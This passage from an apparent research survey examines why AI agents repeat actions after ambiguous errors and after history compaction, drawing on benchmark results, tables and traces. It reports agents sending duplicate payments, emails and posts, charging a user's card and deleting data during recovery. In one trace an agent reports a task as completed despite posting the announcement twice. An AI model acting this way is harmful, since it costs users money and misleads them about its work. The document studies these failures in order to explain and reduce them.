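| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5 | 79.1 | 47.2 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4 | 76.7 | 49.9 | 20 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50.2 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 26 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.3 | 39.9 | 64.0 | 28 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 33.1 | 19.7 | 64.1 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 39.8 | 27.6 | 64.1 | 26 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.9 | 33.6 | 65.9 | 22 |
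| Qwen3.5 27B | 48.0 | 28.9 | 66.2 | 30 |
| GLM-5 | 65.6 | 45.3 | 72.7 | 29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.4 | 77.5 | 29 |
| Average | 69.5 | 56.6 | 49.7 | 20 |

On average, the models mishandled the fault in 49.7% of runs. Of the mishandled runs, 41.3% produced a duplicate. In another 51.2%, the agent retried blindly, and only the app's refusal of the second request prevented a duplicate.

In only 0.2% of the mishandled runs, an action failed and the agent never repeated it. This is what one would expect if models treat an error as proof that nothing happened. The instructions may have contributed, because they told the agent to act on its own and never ask for confirmation.

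Stronger models usually failed fewer tasks because of the fault, but a model's general ability poorly predicted how carefully it retried. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 83.1% of the tasks when the fault was absent, but had the highest mishandling rate of the 16 models. GPT-5.6 Sol was better at the tasks than GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, but mishandled the fault more often than either.

### Eight coworkers, nine payments

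One BACKDROP task asks the agent to send $200 through Venmo to each of the user's eight coworkers and then email them. The first payment, to a coworker called Alex, goes through but returns an HTTP 500 error. Lia and Dipta compare two runs of this task by Claude Sonnet 5.

In one run, the agent checks its payments to Alex after the error, finds the $200, and pays only the other seven coworkers. In the other run, it restarts the payments from Alex without checking. Alex receives a second $200, which brings the total to $1,800 instead of $1,600. The extra payment empties the Venmo balance, so the agent pays the last coworker with the user's card.

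Both runs pass all eleven requirements of AppWorld's evaluator, so a developer comparing only pass rates would consider them equally good. The evaluator checks who received money and whether each payment was $200, so it misses a second $200 payment to Alex. Among all BACKDROP runs in which a repeated action took effect twice, 20.6% still passed.

The case also shows that the same model can make the right choice in one attempt and the wrong one in the next. A company that tests its agent only once on a task like this could easily miss the wrong choice.

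### Why the two experiments disagree

GPT-5.6 Sol produced duplicates in 1% of LIMBO episodes where a check could show whether the action had taken effect, but in about 19% of BACKDROP runs with the fault. The real gap is probably larger, because the LIMBO figure counts only episodes in which at least part of the action had taken effect, while the BACKDROP figure also includes runs in which it had not and a retry was correct.

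BACKDROP's instructions, unlike LIMBO's, don't ask for each action to happen exactly once. That may explain some of the difference, but removing that request from LIMBO only raised the frontier models' rate from 4% to 7%. BACKDROP also rules out asking for help, while LIMBO provides an operator who knows the answer.

The agents also work differently, since LIMBO's write separate tool calls and AppWorld's write short Python programs that can contain a loop of payments. If the first payment returns an error, the natural next step is to run the program again, which repeats that payment even though it may already have worked. No experiment has tested these explanations separately.

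### Errors in the agent's own code

The evidence that rerunning code causes duplicates is better when the error comes from the code itself. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) examined 13,988 recorded AppWorld runs without adding any faults. They looked for programs that had crashed after running a line that changes something in an app, such as one that adds an item to a cart and saves an address, then crashes while placing the order.

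In 70.6% of the 1,897 such crashes found, the agent rewrote the program and issued the earlier actions again. A Python error is much less ambiguous than a timeout because it normally gives the line where the program stopped, so the agent could often have worked out that the earlier lines had run. It seems to have treated one failed line as a failure of the whole program.

Repeating the earlier actions is sometimes correct, for instance if the agent has emptied the cart in the meantime. Trofimov and Novikov replayed a sample of 200 crashes to find out how often the recovery did harm. In 143 cases, they could confirm that the program had changed something before crashing and could judge the outcome. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 of these, and 20 of the 30 involved duplicates. In the other ten, the agent deleted data or took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product. After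 weighting the sample to match the full set of crashes, they estimate that 24.6% of such recoveries do harm, with a 95% interval of 15.6% to 34.4%.

Most of the sample comes from a simulated shopping app and from older models. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B produced duplicates in 15 of 56 confirmed cases, compared with 4 of 77 for the newer gpt-oss-20b. However, gpt-oss-20b ran in only one setup, and Trofimov and Novikov warn against crediting the model for the difference. The study still matters because the errors that made agents repeat finished work were ordinary programming mistakes that nobody had planted.

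### More at stake, but no more care

A careful person would check more thoroughly before repeating a payment than before setting an alarm again. Neither benchmark found this pattern in agents.

After an ambiguous error in LIMBO, agents repeated the action without checking in 9.6% of episodes where it was irreversible and 6.3% where it was reversible. The difference could easily be chance, since Li's 90% interval for it runs from −1.6 to 8.5 percentage points. The irreversible actions were emails and ticket comments. Charges counted as reversible because the agent could refund them, so the comparison doesn't show whether agents take particular care with money.

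BACKDROP puts tasks involving money in a separate group, together with those involving passwords and other credentials. Agents mishandled the fault in 53.5% of those runs, compared with 43.6% for changes that the user could easily reverse. The tasks in the two groups also differ in other ways, so the higher rate may not be due to the money, but there is no sign that money made agents more careful.

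### When a success looks like a failure

An agent could also repeat an action because it doesn't recognize a success. A service may confirm an action with an empty reply, such as HTTP 204 "No Content". It may also answer "accepted" or "pending", which usually means that it has taken the request but not finished the work. An agent that expected "payment complete" might read any of these as a failure and pay again.

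Nobody appears to have measured how often models misread error messages. The closest controlled test is in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paused AppWorld agents just after a successful change and replaced the app's confirmation with the error "The operation did not take effect; no application data was changed." GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from that point. They completed 38% of the tasks with the false error and 49% with the true confirmation.

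Some of the lost tasks may have involved duplicates, but these figures measure task success and don't count repeated actions. The false error also removed details that some confirmations contain, such as the ID of a sent email, which the agent might have needed later. An agent that believed the error would have been misled by a false statement, which is different from misreading a correct reply, such as by taking "pending" to mean "failed".

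There is less evidence on empty replies. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), which tests agents that control business software from the command line, lists an empty response among the failures. That was probably correct in its tests, where the usual cause was a request of the wrong type. Treating an empty response as a failure would be wrong for a service that confirms changes that way. The damage may be limited, because services often use empty replies for updates and deletions, which tend to be safe to repeat.

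Harnesses can cause similar confusion. Joshi found that his own harness reported a model's refusal as an empty reply and then resent the request. The retry used only extra computing time, but the user never learned that the model had refused.

The few traces of agents handling "pending" and similar replies are mildly reassuring. In *Descriptive Dispatch of Computational Work* (2026), agents submitted simulation jobs to a computing cluster and commonly checked a job twice to see it change from "pending" to "running", which is the right response. They also submitted jobs more than once on average because of retries, but the study doesn't link those retries to "pending" replies.

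In LIMBO, deployments start as "queued" and take about a minute to finish, yet the episodes without a fault produced no duplicates. This is only a hint, because just two of the twelve kinds of task include a deployment and the tool descriptions explain these stages in advance. An agent using a poorly documented service would have less help.

On the command line, timeouts and success codes can both mislead an agent. *RECEIPT* (2026), a study of commands that don't return as agents expect, points out that a long software build and a program waiting for input can both end in a timeout. Retrying the command could start a second build or leave a second program waiting. A command can also return status 0, the normal code for success, after skipping the requested action. An agent that trusts this code will leave the work undone.

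## When does checking first still lead to a duplicate?

Checking for a payment before sending it again prevents a duplicate only if the check can find the payment. This can fail in three ways. In a late commit, the payment doesn't exist yet when the agent checks. In a lagging read-back, or stale read, the payment has gone through but the list the agent reads doesn't show it yet. In a redelivery, the agent has no reason to check.

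The table follows a $480 payment, sent without an idempotency key, through each of these. The times are illustrative.

| Time after the request | Late commit | Lagging read-back | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | The service queues the request | The service pays, but the network loses the reply | Two copies arrive and the service pays twice |
| 2 s | | | The agent reads "success" and moves on |
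| 30 s | The agent reads "request timed out" | The agent reads "request timed out" | |
| 35 s | The agent lists the payments and finds none | The agent lists the payments and finds none | |
| 40 s | The agent pays again | The agent pays again | |
| 90 s | The service completes the first request | | |
| 121 s | | The first payment appears in the list, which runs two minutes behind | |
| Total payments | 2 | 2 | 2 |

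An empty result after a timeout is therefore weak evidence, but models tend to pay again. In Liu and colleagues' test of option order, where the models had no key to use, GPT-5.6 Terra chose to retry after an empty result in 93% of decisions and GPT-5.4 in 76%. Labeling the evidence "weak" lowered these rates by only 2 and 6 percentage points, perhaps because the prompt didn't explain why it was weak.

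### Late commits

Li reproduces a LIMBO run in which Claude Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release. The agent tried to post the announcement on LinkedIn, but the request timed out. It listed the recent LinkedIn posts, posted the announcement again, and then listed the posts once more. Ninety seconds after the first request, the original post went up as well. The agent reported the task as completed.

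LIMBO's LinkedIn list is always up to date, so the agent had not misread anything. The post really didn't exist when it checked.

The six frontier models produced duplicates in 56% of episodes with a late commit, compared with 0.5% when only the reply was lost. The table gives each model's duplicate rate. Its first column of figures gives the combined rate for faults that a check can settle, for comparison.

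| Model | A check can settle it (%) | Late commit (%) | Redelivery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 25 | 74 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 46 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 65 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 68 | 74 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 | 59 | 74 |
| Grok 4.7 | 11 | 72 | 75 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43 | 70 | 75 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83 | 84 | 85 |

Claude Opus 5.5 never produced a duplicate when a check could settle the outcome, but after late commits it produced them about as often as the two weaker models. GPT-6 Astra produced them less often. The 95% interval for its duplicate rate is 13% to 42%, below Grok 4.7's interval of 55% to 85%, so the gap between those two is probably not due to chance.

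In another trace, GPT-6 Astra had the same kind of announcement to make, received the same timeout on LinkedIn and also listed the posts. It then asked the simulated human operator what had happened instead of posting again, and only one announcement went out.

Agents that sent the request again within a minute of the timeout produced a duplicate in 69% of 297 episodes. In the other episodes, they presumably reused a key or repeated a harmless action, such as setting a status. All 123 agents that waited at least 60 seconds before resending produced a duplicate.

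Nearly all of the 123 were using a service whose list lags, and they had waited for the documented lag, but they counted from the error. Suppose an agent asks a service to send an email, gets a timeout after 30 seconds and knows that the Sent folder can run two minutes behind. It waits two minutes and checks at 150 seconds. But the service sent the email at 90 seconds, so it may not appear in the folder until 210 seconds. The agent finds nothing and sends a second email, a minute after the first one went out. It needed to count from when the service sent the first email, but it had no way of knowing that time.

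The figure of 123 out of 123 covers only episodes where the agent resent the request, so it does not show that waiting causes duplicates. It leaves out agents that waited long enough to find their email and so had no reason to resend it. Of the 84 late-commit episodes where the agent never resent the request, all but 1% ended with the action done exactly once.

The length of the delay made little difference. In a comparison of four models, the duplicate rate was 61% when the request always took 90 seconds and 66% when it took between 40 seconds and two hours. Most agents had probably sent the request again before even the shorter delays ended.

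However, all of LIMBO's late commits take at least 40 seconds. A payment that goes through two seconds after the timeout may already be in the list by the time the model has written its query. The 56% is therefore a poor guide to requests that only just miss their deadline, which may be more common.

Late commits can also happen on real payment systems. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web services in digital currency. A company called a facilitator submits each payment to a blockchain. If the facilitator stops waiting before the blockchain confirms the payment, it can report that settlement failed while the payment is still pending, and the payment may then go through.

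An agent that believed this report and signed a new payment could pay twice. Resubmitting the original signed payment would be safer, because the currency's software accepts each signed payment only once. Ling and colleagues studied the opposite loss, in which one payment buys a service more than once, and produced it in 3 of 50 test rounds. They don't report an agent paying twice.

### Why more checking does not help

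A better check might seem to be the answer, but Li proves that checking alone cannot always prevent duplicates. The proof concerns an action that is not safe to repeat, sent without a key, whose request times out at time t₀. It compares two possible worlds:

- In W_absent, the request never executes.
- In W_late, the request executes at t₀ + δ, where δ is the delay after the timeout.

Let π be the agent's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses its next step from what it has observed so far. Let λ be the lag before a completed action becomes visible to a check. Li's Proposition 1 then reads:

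Checking first still leads to a duplicate when the original request takes effect after the agent has checked and retried. Suppose an agent always completes the task within a certain time if the original request was lost. If the request was only delayed, and takes effect long enough after that time, the agent will always produce a duplicate, because its checks show the same thing in both cases until after it has retried.

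For the $480 payment, the proof goes as follows:

1. In W_absent, the supplier gets paid only if the agent sends a second request. Since π always completes the task within T, it sends this request at some time t_r ≤ t₀ + T.
2. In W_late, the original payment doesn't become visible until t₀ + δ + λ. Until then, every check returns the same result as in W_absent.
3. Because δ > T + λ, the time t_r comes before the original payment is visible. The agent has observed the same things in both worlds, so it sends the second request in W_late too.
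4. The service also executes the original request at t₀ + δ, and the supplier receives two payments.

Suppose the agent always finishes within ten minutes and the list of payments lags by two minutes. Any original request that executes more than twelve minutes after the timeout will then lead to a duplicate, even if the agent checks every second.

The condition is stricter than necessary. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart until the original payment becomes visible, so δ + λ > T is enough. In the example, a delay of just over eight minutes would be sufficient. A longer lag therefore makes duplicates possible at shorter delays, as it did for the agents that waited for the Sent folder.

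An agent can avoid the duplicate by sometimes leaving the task unfinished. But it can't distinguish a request that never ran from one that runs late enough for the check to miss it. If it resends 70% of the time in the first case, it also resends 70% of the time in the second, creating a duplicate.

The proof does not apply if something does tell them apart, such as a status query that returns "pending". Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, simulated services with such a query. In 1,296 episodes that began with a pending request, OpenAI models tried to repeat the action only six times after reading that it was still in progress. GPT-6 Luna made all six attempts. None caused a duplicate, because the safeguards blocked five and the service recognized the other as a repeat.

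The instructions may explain much of what looks like a very good result for status queries. In more than half of the episodes, the agent had instructions to check again if the request was in progress. In the rest, the agents were so passive that they seldom sent a request again, even when the original had never run.

Retinraj also worked through what happens if the status query wrongly returns "absent" while the request is pending. He tested a safeguard that blocks any retry until the agent has read "absent". The safeguard prevented duplicates when the query result was correct, but when it was wrong, the agent could create a duplicate with only two calls, the check and the retry.

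### What a time limit changes

An agent can avoid the duplicate if the service guarantees that a request will take effect within a fixed time after the timeout or not at all. The agent waits for that time plus the lag in the list it checks. If the list then shows nothing, the action didn't happen and never will. With a limit of 90 seconds and a list that lags by two minutes, the agent would have to wait three and a half minutes after each ambiguous error.

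The limit has to come from the service, because an agent that assumes a limit of 90 seconds will still duplicate a payment that takes two hours. According to Li, few services publish such a limit, and none of LIMBO's tools has one.

Each transaction on the Solana blockchain refers to a recent block, and the network rejects the transaction once that reference is too old. The x402 documentation describes a cache that relies on this expiry. The cache keeps a record of each Solana payment for 120 seconds, about twice the lifetime of the reference, and rejects any attempt to settle the same payment again in that time.

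### When the list is out of date

If the action has already happened but the list doesn't show it yet, an agent that knows the maximum lag can avoid a duplicate by waiting that long before trusting an empty result. The agent can safely start the wait when the error arrives, because the action took effect before then.

Li studied 947 episodes in which the action had worked but the reply was lost, and the agent checked a list before deciding whether to resend. The agent created a duplicate in 13.4% of episodes when the list lagged and in 0.8% when it was up to date.

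Agents use the documentation. LIMBO's tool descriptions normally include the lag times for lists that update late. When Li removed all statements about how current each list is, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34% across 216 matched episodes. The removed text also included assurances that some lists are always up to date, so losing the lag times may not account for the whole increase.

Li added a sentence to each relevant tool warning that repeating the call would not be safe, but the duplicate rate went from 22% to 24%. The models probably already had the information that sending an email twice produces two emails, but they had no way to find out whether the first one had been sent.

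Out-of-date lists may also explain some of the duplicates that Mansoor and colleagues could not eliminate. They wrapped an agent in software that checked for the result of an action before allowing a retry. The software prevented all duplicates when faults were rare, but duplicates still occurred in 16% of runs at the medium fault level and 20% at the high one. The researchers acknowledge that the check fails if it reads outdated information, but they don't break the remaining duplicates down by cause. Each percentage also comes from only 25 runs per task.

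### When having no list is better

In LIMBO, agents did better with a service that gave them no way to check than with services that did. The table covers frontier models and actions that create something new each time, such as sending emails or publishing posts. The faults are lost replies, misleading server errors, late commits and half-finished batches.

| What the agent can check | Duplicate rate (%) | What agents usually did |
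|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | Asked the operator (87% of episodes) |
| An up-to-date list | 28 | Checked the list (96%) |
| A lagging list | 31 | Checked the list (89%) |

Agents that could check did so, then trusted an empty result even when the request was still in progress. Those that could not check usually asked a person who knew the answer. The operator's 15-minute delay may also have helped, because a request running 90 seconds late would have finished by then.

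Li concludes that a list that can't show delayed actions is worse than no list. That conclusion is fair for LIMBO, but it depends on the mix of faults. Up-to-date lists nearly eliminated duplicates after lost replies, so their 28% duplicate rate must come largely from the injected late commits. If a real service rarely commits late, removing its list would probably do more harm than good.

The comparison is also limited because posting on X is the only action in LIMBO without any read-back, and not every business has someone who can look up the true outcome. When Li tested an operator who never answers, the overall duplicate rate was 26%, compared with 28% when the operator responds, so agents left without an answer did not simply resend everything. But those figures combine all the services, most of which have a list to check.

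### Redelivery

Redelivery usually happens because a network or queue is built to deliver every message at least once. A queue keeps a message until the receiving program confirms that the message has been processed. If that confirmation gets lost, the queue delivers the message again, and a service that doesn't detect the duplicate pays again.

Eight of the nine models produced duplicates in 74% or 75% of these episodes. The similarity suggests the model's judgment hardly mattered. In the remaining quarter, the action was probably harmless to repeat, or the agent had sent a key with its first request.

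A suspicious agent could list the payments after every success and refund any extra one, but that would only limit the damage.

### What the model could have avoided

For late commits and redelivery together, the tool contract accounted for 81% of the variation that Li's analysis explained, and the choice of model accounted for 8%. In some cases, though, the model does contribute to the duplicate.

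Li tested whether better information would reduce duplicates by giving the software around four of the models access to facts that are normally hidden. When the software had access to the true current state of every service, but not to requests in progress, the duplicate rate after late commits fell from 61% to 46%, so most of the duplicates remained. When it also had access to requests in progress, the rate fell to 0%.

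The 46% is not inevitable, because an agent can always decline to resend a request and either ask a person or report the outcome as uncertain. Some of the difference also comes from how cautious a model is. When Li removed the instruction to perform each action exactly once, the duplicate rate after late commits rose from 58% to 71%, while the rate after redelivery rose only from 74% to 75%.

Models that can leave an outcome unresolved don't do so consistently. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all 128 decisions in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, yet it produced duplicates after 65% of LIMBO's late commits. The tests differed in their tasks, settings and number of chances to act. Liu and colleagues allowed a single decision, while a LIMBO agent can make up to 40 tool calls, any of which could resend the request.

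Once an agent has sent a request without a key, it can't stop a redelivery of that request from creating a duplicate. Across all the faults in this test, the software that could see requests in progress still produced duplicates in 105 episodes, and 95% of those episodes were redeliveries to services that don't accept keys.

LIMBO uses simulated services and delays that Li chose, so it can't show how often real services commit late or receive a request twice. Trofimov and Novikov studied naturally occurring failures, but those don't show this either. In the crashes they confirmed, the earlier changes were already visible in the app's database when the agent resumed, so a check could have found them.

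## Why does an agent repeat finished work after its history is summarized?

When a harness compacts an agent's history, the summary may leave out the confirmation that an action worked, so the agent may repeat the action. An agent can also lose its history when its process stops, but compaction shortens the record while the agent keeps running.

### How compaction works

Developers measure the context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Compaction keeps a long run within it in four steps:

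1. The harness counts the tokens in the prompt and starts a compaction when they pass a threshold.
2. It sends the history to a language model, often the same one that runs the agent, with a fixed request for a summary.
3. It builds a new prompt from the standing instructions, the summary and, in many harnesses, the most recent messages word for word.
4. The agent continues from the new prompt.

Agents often compact their history well before the context window is full, partly because models become less accurate as their prompts grow. Nous Research's *Context Compression and Caching*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent Hermes, gives a default threshold of half the context window. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Slipstream* that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. An agent may therefore compact its history many times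 during a long task.

Some harnesses try simpler measures before they summarize the history. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), Claude Code shortens large tool outputs before it asks for a summary, and the coding agent OpenCode can delete the outputs of old tool calls. These measures can remove the confirmation of a payment, because the confirmation is the output of the tool call.

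When the prompt fills up again, the harness summarizes the earlier summary together with the messages that followed it, so a payment missing from one summary will usually be missing from all later ones. Most harnesses store the full transcript and could go back to it, but rereading it each time would be slow and expensive. In an example from Tirmazi and colleagues, condensing 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary with Claude Fable 5 costs $13, and writing the summary takes about 26 minutes.

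The wording of the harness's summarization prompt also affects what survives. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompts that OpenClaw and Hermes use. OpenClaw's prompt calls for the goal, finished and unfinished tasks, key decisions and next steps. It includes an instruction to preserve exact file paths, function names and error messages, which suits programming, but no specific instruction to preserve the name of each person the agent has emailed or the number of each invoice it has paid. For later compactions, the prompt requires the model to keep everything in the earlier summary, but also allows it to remove anything no longer relevant. A model could easily remove a list of sent emails under that exception.

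Hermes uses a more detailed summary template, which includes a numbered list of completed actions, each with its target and outcome. The model must describe finished work as dated facts in the past tense. Hermes also puts a note before every summary with an instruction to avoid repeating the work described there.

Sometimes the agent gets no summary. If the model that writes summaries has a smaller context window than the agent's model, the history may not fit. According to Nous Research, Hermes then logs a warning and drops the middle of the conversation without replacing it. Nous Research calls this the most common cause of poor compaction.

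### Forty payment reminders

Suppose a company asks an agent to email a payment reminder to each of 40 customers with overdue invoices, and the harness summarizes the history after the 25th email. The agent can't tell from the billing system who has already been emailed, because a reminder doesn't change an invoice and all 40 customers still appear as overdue. If the agent relies only on the summary, the number of repeated reminders depends on how the summary records the emails already sent.

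| What the summary contains | Emails sent afterward | Repeats | Customers who get no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The names of the 25 customers | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| "25 of 40 sent", and the customer list is in the same order | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| "25 of 40 sent", but the customer list is now in a random order | 15 | about 9 | about 9 |
| "Reminders are being sent", and the agent starts from the top | 40 | 25 | 0 |
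| "All reminders sent" | 0 | 0 | 15 |

A correct count of sent reminders doesn't prevent repeats if the order of the list changes. Suppose the agent has emailed 25 of 40 customers and the list is then shuffled. The agent skips the first 25 names and emails the other 15, each of whom has a 25 in 40 chance of having already received a reminder. On average, about 9 customers are expected to receive a second reminder, and the same number receive none.

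The vague summary can do more damage on a long run. Suppose the prompt has room for only about 25 reminders before the next compaction. The agent starts from the top and emails the first 25 customers again, and then the harness compacts the history again. If the new summary is just as vague, the agent goes back to the top. This repeats until somebody notices or the run reaches a limit, with the first 25 customers getting another reminder in every cycle and the last 15 getting none.

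A real agent could avoid repeating work even with a vague summary. If the harness keeps the last few messages word for word, the agent can see that it has just emailed customer 25 and continue with customer 26. It could also check the Sent folder, but it would need a reason to do so.

### A missing, wrong or unused record

After compaction, an agent may repeat finished work because the summary leaves out the action, because the summary describes it incorrectly, or because the model fails to use a correct description.

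Missing records seem to be the most common problem. *Slipstream* examined two fairly small models on programming and web research tasks and attributed roughly 90% of the compaction failures to omissions. In one trace, an agent had three candidate answers and had partly verified the right one, "Tom". The summary listed only the other two, so the agent investigated those and never returned to Tom.

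These errors tend to appear soon after compaction. On the web research tasks, 97% of the first visible errors came in the agent's first step. On the programming tasks, 60% came in the first step and 88% within the first three. An operator looking for repeated emails should therefore start with the actions just after each compaction.

A summary can easily hold 25 names, but the items in a large job are harder to fit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses and had Anthropic's compaction service summarize the conversation. They specified in the request that the summary would be used only to check whether a given address was on the list. The summaries were about 1,800 characters long, and the model's answers were no better than guesses, with error rates of 51% to 56%. With the full list in the prompt, the error rate was 2%.

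The dangerous error for an agent sending emails is to miss an address that is on its list of finished work, because it then sends a second email. After its history was summarized, the model made this error for 63% to 97% of the listed addresses, depending on the run, compared with 4% when it had the full list. A summary that short could not record 15,000 arbitrary addresses exactly, however well it was written. An agent with thousands of customers to contact needs a list of finished work stored outside its prompt.

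Wrong records are rarer but can lead to actions that nobody requested. In another *Slipstream* trace, an agent had to remove a function's calls from one file but keep them in a second. After it finished the first file, compaction changed the task to removing the function everywhere. The agent then changed the second file too, which broke the program.

A wrong record can also make an agent stop too soon. In *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), twelve models summarized half-finished tasks, and the same agent continued from each summary. With its full history, the agent had solved every one of these tasks in all three attempts. With summaries about a tenth as long as the original history, it solved 56.7% on average, and 68.5% with those from the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5.

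The agent often repeated work until it ran out of permitted actions when information was missing from the summary, and was more likely to stop early when the summary presented a tentative finding as settled. The test allowed only as many further actions as the original successful run had needed, so even harmless rereading could turn a success into a failure. The low scores therefore don't imply a similar rate of duplicate effects.

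JetBrains' *When Tool-Calling Becomes an Addiction* (July 2025) describes both missing and unused records. JetBrains engineer Denis Domanskii was testing a programming agent built on Koog, the company's agent framework. After about 100 messages, the harness compacted the history, and the agent started the whole task again.

Domanskii found that the model had responded to the request for a summary with another tool call, which the harness saved as the summary, so it contained no facts about the work. When he removed all the tools, the model still tried to call one. He concluded that the model was following the pattern set by a hundred messages of tool calls and results. Putting the whole history into a single block of text, so that it no longer looked like a conversation to continue, produced proper summaries.

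But the agent still explored the project from the beginning. It now had the facts and worked faster, yet it did not treat them as a record of its own progress. Domanskii solved this by presenting the summary as the agent's own message, saying that it had been working on the task and had compressed its memory. He then added a short reply telling it to continue.

Domanskii could read what the harness had saved, so the missing summary is well established. His explanation of why the agent ignored a good summary is less certain, because he reports one debugging session and no comparison over many runs. Still, a correct list of the 25 customers already emailed may not prevent duplicates if the agent doesn't treat those emails as its own.

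### What changes right after compaction

Min and colleagues measured the effect of compaction by giving an agent two versions of the same history. They ran the test in AppWorld, the set of simulated apps from the earlier experiments on errors. They used MiniMax-M3 as both agent and summarizer, and adapted the compaction procedure from OpenClaw.

At each of 590 compaction points, the researchers restored the apps to the same state and let the agent continue several times, for a total of 4,640 runs. In half of the runs, the agent still had the full messages since the previous compaction. In the other half, a new summary replaced all of those messages except the latest exchange. Each run lasted up to five actions, which the agent carried out in the simulated apps.

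On the agent's first action after compaction, the app rejected 10.8 more actions with an error per 100 runs, and the agent repeated 3.1 more actions per 100 runs. The increase in repeats was larger on the second action, and both increases lasted through the fifth.

This timing suggests that the agent first tried to continue, ran into errors because it no longer had some detail, and then repeated earlier calls to recover it. Some of the blocked actions may also have been attempts to redo finished work that the app would not accept twice, but Min and colleagues don't report how many.

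They also tested whether the agent recognized that it had finished. For every run with at least one compaction, they went back to the last decision before the agent ended the task and sampled ten possible next actions for each version of the history. The agent ended the task in 44.6% of samples with a summary limited to about 2,000 tokens, compared with 66.6% with its full history. Otherwise, it often kept working or gave an answer that the task didn't require. An agent that doesn't stop after sending its 40th reminder could send a 41st, though it won't necessarily do so.

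In another comparison, Min and colleagues measured how far the agent's choice of next action moved away from its choice with the full history. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the score was 0.149 when the recent messages remained in full, 0.233 when a summary included them and 0.289 when they were missing entirely. The summary therefore preserved only part of the recent messages' influence:

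(0.289 − 0.233) / (0.289 − 0.149) = 0.40, or about 40%.

These tests show that compaction changes what an agent does next, but they don't show which of the three failures is responsible. Min and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish missing records from wrong or unused ones.

### Why dropping old messages can work as well

A harness can also make room by deleting the oldest messages and keeping the recent ones unchanged. Everything in the deleted messages is lost, but in Min and colleagues' first experiment, with 147 AppWorld tasks, deletion worked as well as summarizing or slightly better at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries were clearly better only at the tightest limit, where the agent passed 72.8% of tasks with them and 42.2% without them.

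When tested on whether it recognized that it had finished, the agent did even better with old messages dropped than with the full history, ending the task in 77.2% of samples. But every sample came from a point where the original run had ended, so the result doesn't show that a short history is safer in general. The agent might also stop too early at other points, which this test could not detect.

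A later experiment used 168 other tasks and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Here the result depended on the model.

| What the agent has of its history | MiniMax-M3, tasks passed (%) | Kimi-K2.7-Code, tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.7 | 82.7 |
| Recent messages only | 63.7 | 58.3 |
| Summary from OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4 | 46.1 |
| Summary from Hermes' prompt | 65.2 | 37.8 |
| Summary from an improved prompt | 77.1 | 84.5 |

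Recent messages can be enough, probably for two reasons. AppWorld's apps keep their data, so an agent can look up a deleted fact again. The recent messages also show the agent what it has just done. In the payment reminder example, an agent that sees its emails to customers 23, 24 and 25 can tell where to continue, which it couldn't do from a summary like "reminders are being sent".

Recent messages reliably show an agent where it left off only if it works through its task in order. Suppose an agent sends reminders to the largest debtors first, then switches to alphabetical order. Without the older messages, it could email the largest debtors again. On the hardest AppWorld tasks, MiniMax-M3 passed 33.3% with recent messages alone and 60.3% with OpenClaw's summaries.

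The results of *CompAct-Bench* also suggest that an agent is more likely to complete a task after compaction if its finished work leaves a trace outside the prompt. When compaction came three quarters of the way through a task, the agent solved 86.1% of the programming tasks but only 34.6% of the web research tasks. A program's files contain the changes already made, whereas the findings of a web search exist only in the agent's history. An email is somewhere in between, because it leaves a copy in the Sent folder but the agent won't see it unless it checks there.

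With both models, agents passed fewer tasks using Hermes' summaries than using OpenClaw's, even though Hermes' summaries list completed actions and include a note against repeating them. The scores count passed tasks rather than duplicate actions, so they don't show that the note failed. Hermes' longer template may have been a poor fit for such a small limit.

To improve OpenClaw's prompt, Min and colleagues compared alternative summaries of the same history by how many extra blocked or repeated actions followed, then had a model rewrite the prompt to favor the better summaries. From five candidates, they chose the prompt with which the agent most often solved a task twice in a row. Much of the harm from compaction therefore seems avoidable, at least in AppWorld. Under the new prompt, the summarizer has to record which items the agent must act on next. In the reminder example, a list of the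 15 remaining customers would prevent repeats as well as a list of the 25 finished ones.

### Repeating a check whose answer is still in memory

Agents would still repeat some work even with a better summary. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that involved answering questions from files, databases, documents and the web. They used compaction unusually often, with the agent rewriting a short working memory after every step. This memory held the goal, the finished work, the values found so far and the open questions.

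Without compaction, the models fell into three groups. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra usually investigated the data before answering. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 often answered without looking at any data, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash often gave up. Compaction increased repeated actions in all three groups. The share of runs with no repeated action fell by 16 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 12 for GPT-6 Astra and 10 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

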